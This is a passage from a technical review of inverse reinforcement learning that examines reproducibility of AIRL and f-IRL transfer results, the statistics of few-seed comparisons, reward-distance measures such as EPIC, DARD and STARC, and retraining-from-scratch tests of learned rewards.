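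Ni and colleagues fit a state-only reward so that a policy trained on it visits the same states as the expert, about as often. They used Fu and colleagues' code for the ant, so their experiment is the closest of the 2020 experiments to the original. The five scores in their table come from at least two experiments.

| Entry | Score in *f-IRL* | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL policy, run unchanged | −29.9 | 2017 paper, maze column; the ant score there is −58.8 |
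| AIRL | 130.3 | 2017 paper, trained with TRPO |
| MaxEnt IRL | 145.5 | new, trained with SAC |
| f-IRL | 141.1 | new, trained with SAC |
| True reward | 315.5 | identical to the 2017 score with TRPO |

Ni and colleagues say openly that they couldn't match the AIRL score in their own run, so they copied it from the 2017 paper, along with the GAIL score. This favored AIRL, which did worse in their run. But the 10.8-point gap between f-IRL and AIRL reflects much more than the difference between the two methods. The scores come from different learners and from demonstrations by different experts, and the f-IRL reward is a neural network, while AIRL's was a weighted sum. The number of demonstrations is also uncertain. One appendix of *f-IRL* gives 16 and another gives 32, and Ni and colleagues note that they don't know how many AIRL had.

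The f-IRL paper does not say that it copied its true-reward score of 315.5. But a new experiment would be very unlikely to match the old TRPO result to the decimal, so the score is almost certainly that result. If so, the transfer gap of 174.4 reflects a difference in learning algorithms as well as in rewards. Arnob's SAC policies averaged 1,089. If that is a fair ceiling, f-IRL reached 13% of the attainable score instead of 45%.

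The GAIL figure is a mistake, because Ni and colleagues took the maze score instead of the ant score next to it. This makes the copied policy look 29 points better than it was and f-IRL's advantage look smaller. The copied policy fails with either score, so the conclusion still holds, but the control did not come from a new run.

In the table's only like-for-like comparison, Ni and colleagues ran MaxEnt IRL, an older maximum-entropy method, with the same learner and network structure as their own method, f-IRL. MaxEnt IRL scored 4.4 points higher than f-IRL. Ni and colleagues claim only that the f-IRL reward enables the disabled ant to move forward, which the table supports.

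An appendix makes the stronger claim that f-IRL beats the baselines by a large margin when it has more demonstrations. It gives f-IRL a score of 232.5 and leaves the other four scores unchanged. But 232.5 is the score of the best seed, while the AIRL score next to it is an average of five runs. Comparing a best seed with an average creates a lead even between identical methods. If scores had a standard deviation of 40, the best of five runs would average 47 points above the mean, and the best of ten would average 62 points above it.

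The choice of which old score to copy also affects the ranking. By 2020, Qureshi and colleagues had published scores of 175.5 for AIRL and 348.4 for EAIRL on an ant with the same injury. If Ni and colleagues had used 175.5 for AIRL instead of 130.3, f-IRL would have come last among the learned rewards. They include EAIRL in their overview of earlier methods but not in the transfer table.

### AIRL in different code bases

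AIRL's score probably failed to reproduce for reasons that had little to do with the change to the ant's legs. Ni and colleagues also tested AIRL as an imitation method on four simulated robots with unchanged dynamics. It reached 19% of the expert's return on the half-cheetah and at most 1% on the other three, and increasing the number of demonstrations from one to 16 made no difference. Other groups got very different results on the healthy ant. The table shows the return of the policy trained alongside the reward, as a share of the expert's.

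| Code base | Learner | Runs | State-only reward | State-action reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | TRPO | 5 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qureshi and colleagues | TRPO | 5 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Ni and colleagues | SAC | 3 | 0.00 | – |
| Luo and colleagues | PPO | at least 3 | 0.92 | 1.06 |

The developers of *imitation*, an open-source library of these algorithms, report 0.98 for AIRL on their version of the ant, averaged over ten runs. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the environments and experts differ. The experts' returns in the table's four papers range from 935 to about 5,900. Still, AIRL nearly matches the expert in two code bases and fails in a third, so the method is unlikely to be inherently incapable of this task.

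The learner is an obvious possible cause, since Ni and colleagues replaced TRPO with SAC. They also weighted SAC's bonus for randomness at 1 for AIRL and 0.2 for f-IRL. They report "tremendous tuning" of the AIRL baseline, so lack of effort was not the problem.

Ni and colleagues could have run the original TRPO code on their own demonstrations, then trained both learned rewards with both learners. Without that, the copied score shows how AIRL did in another experiment, and the reimplemented score mainly reflects the reimplementation. DARL's comparison with AIRL is more reliable in this respect, because Luo and colleagues first checked that their version of AIRL could imitate the expert.

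### How much three, five or ten runs can show

Suppose someone repeated the comparison between f-IRL and AIRL under equal conditions, and scores had a standard deviation of 30 between runs. That number is hypothetical but close to the 27 that Qureshi and colleagues measured for AIRL.

The usual 95% confidence interval for an average of n runs extends t × 30/√n to either side. The factor t accounts for having only a rough estimate of the spread from a few runs. It is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. For the difference between two methods with n runs each, the interval extends t × 30 × √(2/n) to either side, and t is 2.78 for three runs per method, 2.31 for five and 2.10 for ten.

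| Runs per method | Interval for one average | Interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±75 | ±68 |
| 5 | ±37 | ±44 |
| 10 | ±21 | ±28 |

(With three runs, the interval for the difference is the narrower one because it uses all six runs to estimate the spread.)

A lead of 11 points is well within every interval in the last column. If the true difference were 11 points, an experiment with five runs per method would detect it less than one time in ten. Detecting it four times in five would take about 120 runs per method. Nobody is likely to do that many runs for such a small difference, and it would be enough to say that the methods performed about equally well.

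Five runs can be enough when the difference is large. EAIRL beat AIRL by 173 points, and the spreads that Qureshi and colleagues report give a 95% confidence interval of about 119 to 227 points for the difference. Chance variation between runs is not a plausible explanation for a gap that large, but they could have tuned one method more carefully than the other, which the confidence interval doesn't account for.

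The intervals also assume that scores cluster around their average, but robots often either learn to walk or fail completely. On the healthy ant with one demonstration, Ni and colleagues report an average of 3,179 for MaxEnt IRL over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 2,721. The expert scored 5,926. A spread that large would be expected if the ant learned to walk in some runs and not in others, and it suggests that the assumed standard deviation of 30 on the disabled ant is too low.

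When the outcome is close to all or nothing, counting successes is more informative than averaging. Even so, a few runs leave the success rate very uncertain. Five successes in five runs are still compatible, at the 95% level, with a method that works only 55% of the time, and ten in ten with one that works 74% of the time.

### Advice that was available

Henderson, Islam and colleagues raised these problems in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018). They trained TRPO ten times on the half-cheetah with identical settings and different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The two average learning curves were so far apart that they looked like results from different algorithms. They also found that implementations of the same algorithm in different code bases could perform very differently. They recommended more runs, significance tests, and full reporting of settings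 for both the baselines and the new method, and they criticised averaging only the best runs. *f-IRL* cites this paper, but to support a remark about how hard it is to specify rewards.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues were more lenient in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They accepted that many laboratories can do only a few runs per task, but asked them to report the uncertainty in their results. They recommended confidence intervals obtained by resampling the runs, plots of the whole distribution of scores, and the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of the runs before averaging. Pooling runs from many tasks makes these intervals narrower, which helps on a benchmark with 26 games but much less when the injured ant is the only task.

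*ConTraIRL* shows how much practice had improved by 2026. Gui and colleagues give a standard deviation with every average, test several targets per robot and vary the parts of their method one at a time. However, the main text doesn't give the number of seeds, and each standard deviation combines variation between seeds with variation between targets. The number of seeds matters for their closest comparison on the ant, where they report 0.93 ± 0.02 for their method and 0.89 ± 0.03 for PCIL, an imitation method that also learns by contrasting expert and learner behaviour. The 95% interval for the difference would include zero if each figure summarised three independent runs, but would just exclude it if each summarised five.

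## The maze test repeated with nine seeds and a direct measure of reward error

In their 2017 maze experiment, Fu and colleagues did not report how well a new policy trained on the frozen reward does in the original maze, before the wall is moved. Gleave and colleagues ran this control in 2020 and found that AIRL's rewards failed it. They also directly measured how far each learned reward was from the true one.

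### Four learned rewards in two mazes

Gleave and colleagues learned a reward for the source maze in four ways. Regression fits a network to the true reward of each sampled transition. Preference learning fits a network to a program's comparisons of five-step fragments. The other two rewards came from AIRL, one depending only on the state and the other on both the state and the action. For each reward, they used PPO to train new policies in the source maze and the target maze, from nine seeds and for a million steps each.

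| Reward | Policy trained alongside | New policy, source maze | New policy, target maze | Retraining gap | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 | – | – |
| Regression | – | −5.47 | −6.30 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Preferences | – | −5.57 | −5.04 | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| AIRL, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 | 22.1 | 16.1 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 | 25.5 | 22.4 |

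The state-only reward lost 16 points in the target maze, but it had already lost 22 in the source maze, so the new wall can't explain the loss. Results from the target maze alone would not have shown this. The policy trained alongside the reward scored −5.43, almost as well as a policy trained on the true reward, so the imitation had worked. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards are reasonable on the transitions that this policy takes but wrong on those that a policy takes early in training.

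Another oddity in the state-action row is that the measured reward failed in both mazes. In theory, a state-action reward absorbs the source dynamics and should fail only after they change, so absorbed dynamics cannot be the whole explanation.

The nine runs on the state-only reward hardly differed. The 95% interval for their average in the source maze is less than 0.1 wide, which suggests that the policies all learned the same wrong behaviour.

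Preference learning has a negative transfer gap, which is unlikely to be due to chance because the score intervals in the target maze do not overlap. The interval is −5.22 to −4.88 for preference learning and −7.14 to −5.82 for the true reward. The learned reward was evidently easier for PPO to learn from, so the score from training on the true reward is not an upper limit here.

These intervals describe only the second stage of the experiment. Gleave and colleagues ran AIRL five times because its results varied so much, and kept the run with the highest true return. They probably measured that return using the policy trained alongside the reward, which turned out to be the least informative measure of the reward itself. The nine seeds therefore provide good evidence about one selected reward, but little about how often AIRL produces a good one.

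The table is also not a fair comparison of learning methods. Regression trained on ten million steps labelled with the true reward and preference learning on five million, while AIRL had 100,000 steps of demonstrations. Gleave and colleagues say they wanted to test ways of measuring rewards, not to rank the algorithms.

### Why the two maze experiments disagree

In 2017 the state-only reward had a transfer gap of 0.37 in the target maze. Three years later it was 16.1. The experiments differ in at least these respects:

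| | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | TRPO | PPO |
| AIRL code | the original | the *imitation* library |
| Form of the reward g | weighted sum | network with two layers of 32 units |
| Protection against forgetting | samples from 20 earlier rounds | none listed |
| Runs | 5 | 9, all on the best of 5 rewards |
| True reward, target maze | −8.45 | −6.59 |

The form of g seems a more likely cause than PPO. PPO may work poorly with the particular scale or shape of AIRL's reward, but it can't be the whole explanation, because it solved both mazes with three other rewards. If g is a network, it can output strange values in corners that the expert never visits, whereas a weighted sum has to continue the trend it learned elsewhere. This is a guess, and testing it would mean running the old code with the new network, or the new code with the old weighted sum.

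In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, a third group, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), repeated an easier part of the experiment, the regression, with the same reward-learning settings. Their policies scored −4.73 on the true reward and −8.02 on the regression reward, with standard errors of 0.48 and 0.95. The gap was 3.3, compared with 0.3 in the earlier experiment, and they say they could not exactly reproduce the earlier returns. Each of their five runs repeated the whole procedure, from collecting data to training the policy, whereas the nine seeds had reused a single learned reward. Differences between learned rewards may therefore account for some of the discrepancy.

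### How the EPIC distance works

The EPIC distance (short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) compares two reward functions in two steps.

The first step removes potential shaping, by replacing each reward R with a canonical form:

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')].

Here S and S' are states drawn independently at random, and A is a random action. Suppose R contains the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The second term of the formula, the average reward for leaving s', contains −γΦ(s'), which cancels γΦ(s'). The third term subtracts the average reward for leaving s, which cancels −Φ(s). Only averages of Φ remain, and the last term removes them. Two rewards that differ only by shaping therefore have the same canonical form.

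The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance either. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Computing the correlation requires a weighted set of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*.

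If every combination of state, action and next state gets equal weight, the canonical form of the delivery robot's true reward is 0.6 for any step into the dock and −0.3 for any other step. The shaped reward that takes s' as an input has the same canonical form, so its EPIC distance from the true reward is 0. The frozen reward, which favoured the left door wherever it led, is 0.59 away. Retraining in the original building gave a gap of 0 for the frozen reward, but EPIC detects the fault even before the rooms are swapped.

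Gleave and colleagues give a subtler case, a three-by-three gridworld with two rewards that they call Path and Cliff. If every move goes where the agent intends, the best plan under both is to walk along the middle row, so a retraining test finds no difference. On a slippery floor the best plans differ, because under Cliff it is better to use the top row. This detour lowers the reward by 1 but avoids the risk of falling into a cliff, which lowers it by 4. As a rough calculation, if the crossing takes two steps and each carries a probability p of slipping over the edge, the expected loss is about 8p, so the detour is better once p exceeds one in eight.

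Gleave and colleagues computed an EPIC distance of 0.27 between Path and Cliff without using any data on slipping. That distance corresponds to a correlation of 0.85, which would count as good agreement in many fields. But two rewards can have a fairly high correlation and still differ in a way that matters when the floor changes.

### Coverage and the Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues sampled transitions in the source maze from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture that switches between the two with probability 0.05 at each step. They also added a reward they designed, Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal.

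| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 |

The AIRL rewards were far from the true reward, so PPO was probably not the main problem. On the expert's transitions, the state-action reward had a correlation of about −0.73 with the true reward after canonicalisation, which is worse than the near-zero correlation expected of a reward unrelated to the task.

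These distances use only data from the source maze, yet they separate the rewards that work in the target maze from those that don't. They are worse at finer distinctions. The regression reward is closer to the true reward than the preference reward is under all three coverage distributions, but it scored 1.3 points lower in the target maze. Gleave and colleagues also found that distance and regret fell together while the rewards were still training. These results cover only four learning methods and one moved wall, so they are weak evidence that EPIC predicts transfer in general.

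Mirage shows that a poorly chosen coverage distribution can hide a bad reward. The random policy rarely reaches the spot and the expert has no reason to go there, so Mirage looks better than any of the learned rewards on data from either policy. But new policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4 in the source maze and −29.1 in the target maze, about as badly as those trained on the worse AIRL reward. Only the mixture of the two policies reveals the problem, because the expert part gets the agent round the wall and the random part makes it stray.

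Retraining revealed the error in Mirage at once. A learner seeks out places where the reward is high, including wrongly high, while a fixed sample includes them only by luck or design. This is a good reason to keep the retraining test even when the true reward is available for a direct comparison. Gleave and colleagues add that retraining also cannot detect errors in transitions that never occur during the test.

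They recommend "broad coverage over plausible transitions", and also tried some deliberately bad choices. When they confined the random policy to a tiny square away from the goal, the regression reward's distance rose to 0.71, the same as the state-only AIRL reward's. They count this as the only change in the ranking of the learned rewards, but in their figures the two AIRL rewards also swap places on data from a policy that heads for the wrong corner.

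EPIC still varies less with the choice of data than the simpler alternatives do. Under one alternative, which correlates the returns of whole episodes, the state-only AIRL reward is 22 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward is when measured on random data, but only 1.5 times as far on expert data. Under EPIC, the ratios are about 8 and 5.

### A guarantee with very large constants

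Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits the *regret*, which is the true return lost by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one:

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ).

‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward. At any time, each of the two optimal policies makes a given transition at most K times as often as the coverage distribution samples it, so a smaller K means better coverage. If the coverage is uniform, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions. The bound then holds for any dynamics on those states and actions, which makes it look useful for transfer.

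For the delivery robot, K is at most 3² × 2 = 18, ‖R‖₂ is 0.58, 1/(1 − γ) is 10 and D is 0.59. These values give a bound of about 990, but the robot can lose at most 9 from the hall. The bound would guarantee a loss below 9 only if the distance D were about 0.005 or less, which is several times smaller than the distance for the best learned reward in the maze.

The bound is even looser for larger problems. The three-by-three gridworld has nine states, five actions and a discount factor of 0.99. For a distance of 0.27, the bound allows a loss of about 175,000 times the typical reward, although the discounted weights of all future steps add up to only 100. Choosing better coverage lowers K, but requires some idea of what the optimal policies will do in the target environment.

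The guarantee still holds in the limit. As the distance shrinks to 0, so does the regret, under all dynamics that the coverage distribution allows for. A large distance does not imply high regret. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same return, so no reward can do harm.

### Should impossible transitions count?

The canonical form averages over next states drawn at random, and most of the resulting transitions could never occur, such as a household robot crossing a room in a single step. Wulfe and colleagues object that a network trained on real movements will give more or less arbitrary outputs for such transitions, and that these errors make the distance unreliable.

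Wulfe and colleagues hand-built a reward for a simulated agent that has to dodge bouncing balls. It was correct (apart from harmless shaping) on every possible transition and pure noise on impossible ones. Policies trained on it did well, scoring 12.2 against 9.6 for policies trained on the unshaped true reward, yet its EPIC distance from the true reward on random data was 0.64. A reward learned by regression also trained good policies, and its distance was 0.69. When the regression was trained on the same random pairs of states that EPIC uses, the distance fell to 0.014. This is convincing evidence that the impossible transitions caused the large distances.

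Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the dynamics:

C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S'') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S'')].

S' is now a state that can follow s, and S'' is one that can follow s'. The last term still pairs states that might not follow each other, but they are close together. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC.

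On a simulated robot arm, policies trained on a regression reward scored 82, while policies trained on a preference reward scored only 33. With EPIC on random data, the preference reward was slightly closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 compared with 0.182 for the regression reward. DARD gave the correct order, with distances of 0.064 for the preference reward and 0.050 for the regression reward, but the gap between them was too small to suggest a performance difference of about 50 points.

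Ignoring impossible transitions is a weakness for transfer, however. A distance based on the delivery robot's old building leaves out the step through the left door into the cupboard, so it misses the fault in the frozen reward. Wulfe and colleagues say that DARD is for cases where the dynamics will stay much the same. EPIC, by contrast, counts even jumps that would be impossible in any building. A natural compromise would be to draw next states from a range of plausible dynamics, but neither group tried it.

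DARD also does badly on this maze. The regression reward's distance on random data was 0.195 with DARD and 0.015 with EPIC. The point mass moves so little in one step that all nearby transitions have nearly the same true reward, so after DARD subtracts their average, much of what remains is noise from the network. Wulfe and colleagues checked this by making each time step five times longer, and the DARD distance dropped to 0.016.

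### Measuring the loss against what the agent could earn

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, question the guarantee itself. Gleave, who helped develop EPIC, is a co-author. EPIC's bound is relative to the size of the reward function over all transitions, which can be very large even if the agent's choices make little difference to its return. In that case, the agent can lose everything it could have gained even when the EPIC distance is small.

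The delivery robot illustrates this. The true reward gives 1 per step in the dock, and a wrong one gives 1 per step in the cupboard. Their EPIC distance is 0.87. If both rewards also give 100 for a step from the dock back to the hall, which the robot cannot take, the distance falls to 0.012 because this large shared value dominates the comparison. That is less than half the distance for the maze's regression reward under its most favourable coverage. With the wrong reward, the robot still goes to the cupboard and loses all 9 points.

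Skalse and colleagues propose a family of distances, called STARC metrics, that ignore such differences. These remove potential shaping and also any movement of reward among the possible next states of an action, then divide by the size of what is left. The version that they recommend for large environments replaces the reward with

c(R)(s,a,s') = E_T[R(s,a,S') − V(s) + γV(S')],

where V is the value function, under R, of some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. This is the advantage of each action for that policy. In effect, STARC asks whether two rewards agree about which actions are better than average, and by how much.

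With a random policy in the original building, the robot's true reward and the frozen reward both give an advantage of 4.5 to the left door and −4.5 to the right, so the STARC distance is 0. After the swap, the true advantages become −4.5 and 4.5 while the frozen ones stay the same, and the STARC distance is the largest possible. EPIC gives 0.59 in both buildings. STARC is far more informative about any one building, but only for someone who knows which building the robot will work in. Skalse and colleagues accept this limitation and advise using the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used.

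The STARC distance provably bounds worst-case regret from above and below. The regret is at most a constant times the STARC distance times the range of true returns that the agent can achieve. There are also always two policies where the one that scores at least as well under the learned reward has a lower true return, by at least another constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. The constants depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1, for example, doesn't by itself determine the size of the loss.

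Skalse and colleagues tested the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the corresponding STARC metric. They computed distance and regret under the same dynamics, which suits STARC, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the measures predict performance after an unforeseen change.

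STARC distance is harder to estimate in larger environments. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, which should be 0. They got 0.90, on a scale where exactly opposite rewards are 2 apart. The estimates were 1.38 for an unrelated random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward, so the three rewards were at least ranked correctly. They suspect that the estimate adds up noise that should cancel out. Until someone fixes this, the estimated STARC distance of a single learned reward in such an environment means little without reference points like these.

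### Low error on the data, high regret in use

A simpler check is to measure a learned reward's average error on held-out data. Skalse and colleagues reject this because the error only applies to the distribution the data came from, and a policy that optimises the reward will move away from that distribution.

Suppose one in a thousand of the robot's recorded steps begins in the cupboard, and the learned reward is 2 there instead of 0 but exactly right everywhere else. The mean squared error is 0.001 × 2² = 0.004, which looks excellent, yet a new policy goes to the cupboard, stays there and loses all 9 points. If only one step in a million began in the cupboard, the error would be a thousand times smaller and the loss would be the same.

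A low enough error rules this out, but how low it must be depends on how often the rarest state that matters appears in the data. For a state-only reward to send the robot the wrong way, its errors in the dock and the cupboard must add up to at least 1. If the data cover the three rooms equally, that takes a mean squared error of at least 0.17. If one step in a thousand is in the cupboard and almost all the others are in the dock, a mean squared error of 0.001 is enough. Mirage has the same problem in the maze. Its tiny distance on the expert's data is accurate for that data, but doesn't measure the error at the spot where the new policy will go.

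### Without a true reward

All these distances require a reference reward to compare with the learned one. Michaud and colleagues note that this limits EPIC mainly to benchmarks. A 2025 survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, likewise recommends distance measures for datasets that contain true rewards.

Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways around this. One is to fit a careful proxy from a large set of human data and compare it with rewards that cost less to learn. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward, a reward that is 0.10 from the proxy is at most 0.15 from the true one. Someone would still have to establish the 0.05 bound. The other is to learn rewards by several methods and trust the largest group that agrees. Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share their data, because none of them will have learned anything about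 places missing from the data.

Later work on reward distances addresses more specific questions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with samples that contain only a few of the possible transitions. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines several distances for different purposes, including one that is 0 whenever two rewards have the same optimal policies under given dynamics. On a dry floor, that distance between Path and Cliff is 0, which is correct if the robot will never work on a wet floor.

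## Retraining from scratch in HalfCheetah: a check without any change of dynamics

AIRL's rewards could not train new policies even in the original maze. McKinney and colleagues looked for the same failure in rewards learned from preferences. The dynamics never change in their experiments, so a poor score can only come from the learned reward, the learner or chance. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues had already trained new policies on frozen rewards for Atari games, but they described the test in only half a page and did not study what makes the failures better or worse.

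### Ten learned rewards, fifty new policies

The task is HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner. Its true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large actions, and a program answers the comparisons in place of a person. The experiment has four steps:

1. SAC trains a policy, called the *sampler*, on the current learned reward.
2. The program compares pairs of 50-step segments of the sampler's behaviour, and the algorithm refits the reward to all the answers so far. These two steps repeat for 50 rounds, with 2,000 comparisons in total.
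3. The experimenters freeze the reward and train a new policy on it from random initial values. The environment and the SAC settings stay the same.
4. The true reward scores both policies.

McKinney and colleagues varied only the sampler's total number of training steps, from 1 million to 8 million, and kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each step budget, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward, which makes 50 retraining runs per budget.

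As the budget grew, the sampler's return rose while the return of policies retrained from scratch fell. Anyone who judged these rewards by the sampler's return, as most earlier work did, would have picked the worst budget for retraining.

The learner is unlikely to explain the trend, because SAC trained every policy with the same settings. The two stages normalised the reward slightly differently, but that difference was the same at every budget, so it is hard to see how it alone could produce the trend.

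### Comparisons that bunch on good behaviour

McKinney and colleagues looked at the segments that the program had compared. In a run with the 8-million-step budget, most of these segments had high true reward, while in a run with 1 million steps they were spread over the whole range. The proposed explanation is that data from the longer run trains the reward to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but leaves it nearly unconstrained on the clumsy movements that every new policy starts with.

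A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. With 50 rounds, the sampler trains for 20,000 steps per round at the smallest budget and 160,000 at the largest. Suppose it needs 500,000 steps to learn to run (an invented figure). The cheetah would then still be learning for about 25 rounds, or 1,000 comparisons, at the smallest budget, but for only about three rounds, or 120 comparisons, at the largest. The effect probably doesn't harm the sampler itself, because while it was still clumsy, the reward had been trained on little except clumsy movement.

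The explanation is plausible, but McKinney and colleagues present it as a hypothesis, and their evidence for it comes from example datasets. A direct test would be to keep the 8-million-step sampler, replace some of its comparisons with ones that include segments from early policies, and check whether the new policies recover.

Skalse and colleagues' warning about low error on held-out data rests on the same general mechanism, for which *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) gives further theoretical support.

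But bunching can't be the only cause of retraining failures. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) fitted rewards to segments from 20 checkpoints of each of four expert training runs. It simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and corrections, then trained new agents on the frozen rewards in ten environments. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the expert. On the ant and a simulated swimmer, the new agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward, even though the data covered all stages of learning.

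The budget effect also has known limits. HalfCheetah's true reward is almost a weighted sum of the network's inputs, and McKinney and colleagues caution that failures in more complex tasks may have other causes. The effect disappeared when they varied the budget in a ten-by-ten gridworld. The new policies did slightly better than their samplers, and more training did not significantly harm them. The EPIC distance from the true reward still started to grow after 400,000 steps, so the reward seems to have got worse in ways that didn't matter for that task. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a sampler in such a small world either finds the best policy in every round or fails to explore at all, so gradual decline is unlikely.

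### Two rooms and an average of five rewards

A *reward ensemble* is a group of reward networks whose average output serves as the reward. Each network trains on its own random resample of the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used ensembles to estimate how uncertain the learned reward was. McKinney and colleagues asked whether ensembles also help with retraining.

The experiment uses a 20-by-20 grid with a wall across the middle and a gap two cells wide. The agent earns reward for staying in the room on one side, the "inside". The new policies were calculated rather than trained, each as the ideal policy for a frozen reward plus a small bonus for randomness. This removes the learner as a possible cause of failure.

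With a single reward network, results varied widely across 20 seeds. Some new policies did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. With an ensemble of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with or without the ensemble, so comparing their scores would not have revealed the difference.

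The samplers spend most of their time inside, so there is little data from outside, and a network can assign a high reward to some cell there by accident. A policy that optimises the reward will go to that cell. Suppose the learned rewards in the 200 or so outside cells have independent errors around zero, with a standard deviation of 5. The largest error will be about 13.7 on average, which is more than the reward of 10 in the best inside cell, so the new policy leaves the room. Averaging five networks reduces the standard deviation to 5/√5 = 2.2 and the largest error to about 6.1, so the policy stays inside.

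That calculation also shows that an ensemble won't help when all five networks make the same mistake, because the average contains it too. Networks that share their data also lack data about the same situations. Metz and colleagues averaged the rewards from their six kinds of feedback. In HalfCheetah the average did as well as the best single kind, but for a two-legged walker it did no better than a typical one.

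McKinney and colleagues tested ensembles only in gridworlds, so it is unknown whether five networks would have fixed the 8-million-step rewards in HalfCheetah. Even in the two rooms, 20 successes out of 20 are compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate as high as about one in seven.

In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in rewards learned from demonstrations, and tried ensembles on harder tasks. They used an adversarial method based on GAIL, whose discriminator takes only states as input and can serve as a reward. When they trained new policies on the final reward in the source environment, the ant's return was negative, and three other simulated robots stopped improving well short of the expert. Sapora and colleagues argue that older IRL algorithms avoided this because they trained a policy to completion on every candidate reward. Newer algorithms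 save time by improving the policy only a little before changing the reward again, so no candidate has to be good enough to train a policy from scratch.

They combined three main remedies: training five policies and five discriminators together, keeping the behaviour of all past policies in a buffer, and occasionally resetting a policy to random values. The table gives the correlation, with standard errors, between the learned and true rewards on the states the learner visited.

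| Version | One policy | Five policies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | −0.02 ± 0.09 | 0.14 ± 0.02 |
| Standard, with buffer | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.43 ± 0.02 |
| Standard, with resets | 0.29 ± 0.16 | 0.63 ± 0.03 |
| All remedies | 0.41 ± 0.12 | 0.67 ± 0.02 |
| All remedies except resets | 0.10 ± 0.11 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |

Using five policies helps in every row but is far from enough without resets. Resets and the buffer put beginners' mistakes back into the data. The improvement from both is some of the best evidence for McKinney and colleagues' explanation, although it comes from a different kind of reward learning. A larger reward network made the correlation worse, so a lack of capacity was not the problem.

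With all the remedies, retraining worked much better, though the walker and the ant still learned slowly. Sapora and colleagues then added a potential-shaping term tuned to speed up retraining, and the ant's score rose to thousands of points above the standard method's.

### Retraining tests in 2025 and 2026

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* includes a retraining test and cites McKinney and colleagues as the motivation for it. The method uses comparisons to learn a correction to a hand-written reward. New policies trained on the corrected rewards came close to the optimum in simulations of traffic control, insulin dosing and pandemic policy, with three seeds each. When training ran longer than it had in the repair procedure, results improved further in the pandemic task but got worse in the insulin task. The hand-written reward may partly explain the good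 results, since it gives sensible values in many places that the comparisons don't cover.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues made retraining the main test in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026). Their method learns a reward from a fixed set of recordings without training a policy on it during the process, so there is no sampler to score. They trained SAC on the finished reward in three mazes and a simulated kitchen, with five runs per result, and report the best or nearly the best final performance in most cases.

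The comparison with other methods is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues plot their own method as a fixed final score and the others as learning curves over the course of reward learning. If those curves show policies trained alongside their rewards, the figure compares a retrained policy with samplers. They also describe the learned rewards as "transferable", but they ran the retrained policies in the original environments, so that claim still needs a test.

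They also compare the learned rewards directly with the true reward, and report an average correlation of 0.77 for their method and 0.66 for AIRL. Metz and colleagues give a reason not to rely on these correlations. Their ant rewards correlated well with the true reward but trained mediocre agents, while some of their rewards for a simulated humanoid correlated poorly but trained agents almost as good as the expert.

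Retraining can also work for language models. In *IR³* (2026), a model trained on a recovered reward scored 4.41 on the true reward. The model whose behaviour was used to recover that reward scored 4.55, and the baseline scored 2.15.

So retraining with a learned reward often fails, but not always. The successes used different methods on different tasks, so it is risky to assume, without testing, that any particular learned reward will work for retraining.

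### Two explanations for a low score in the target

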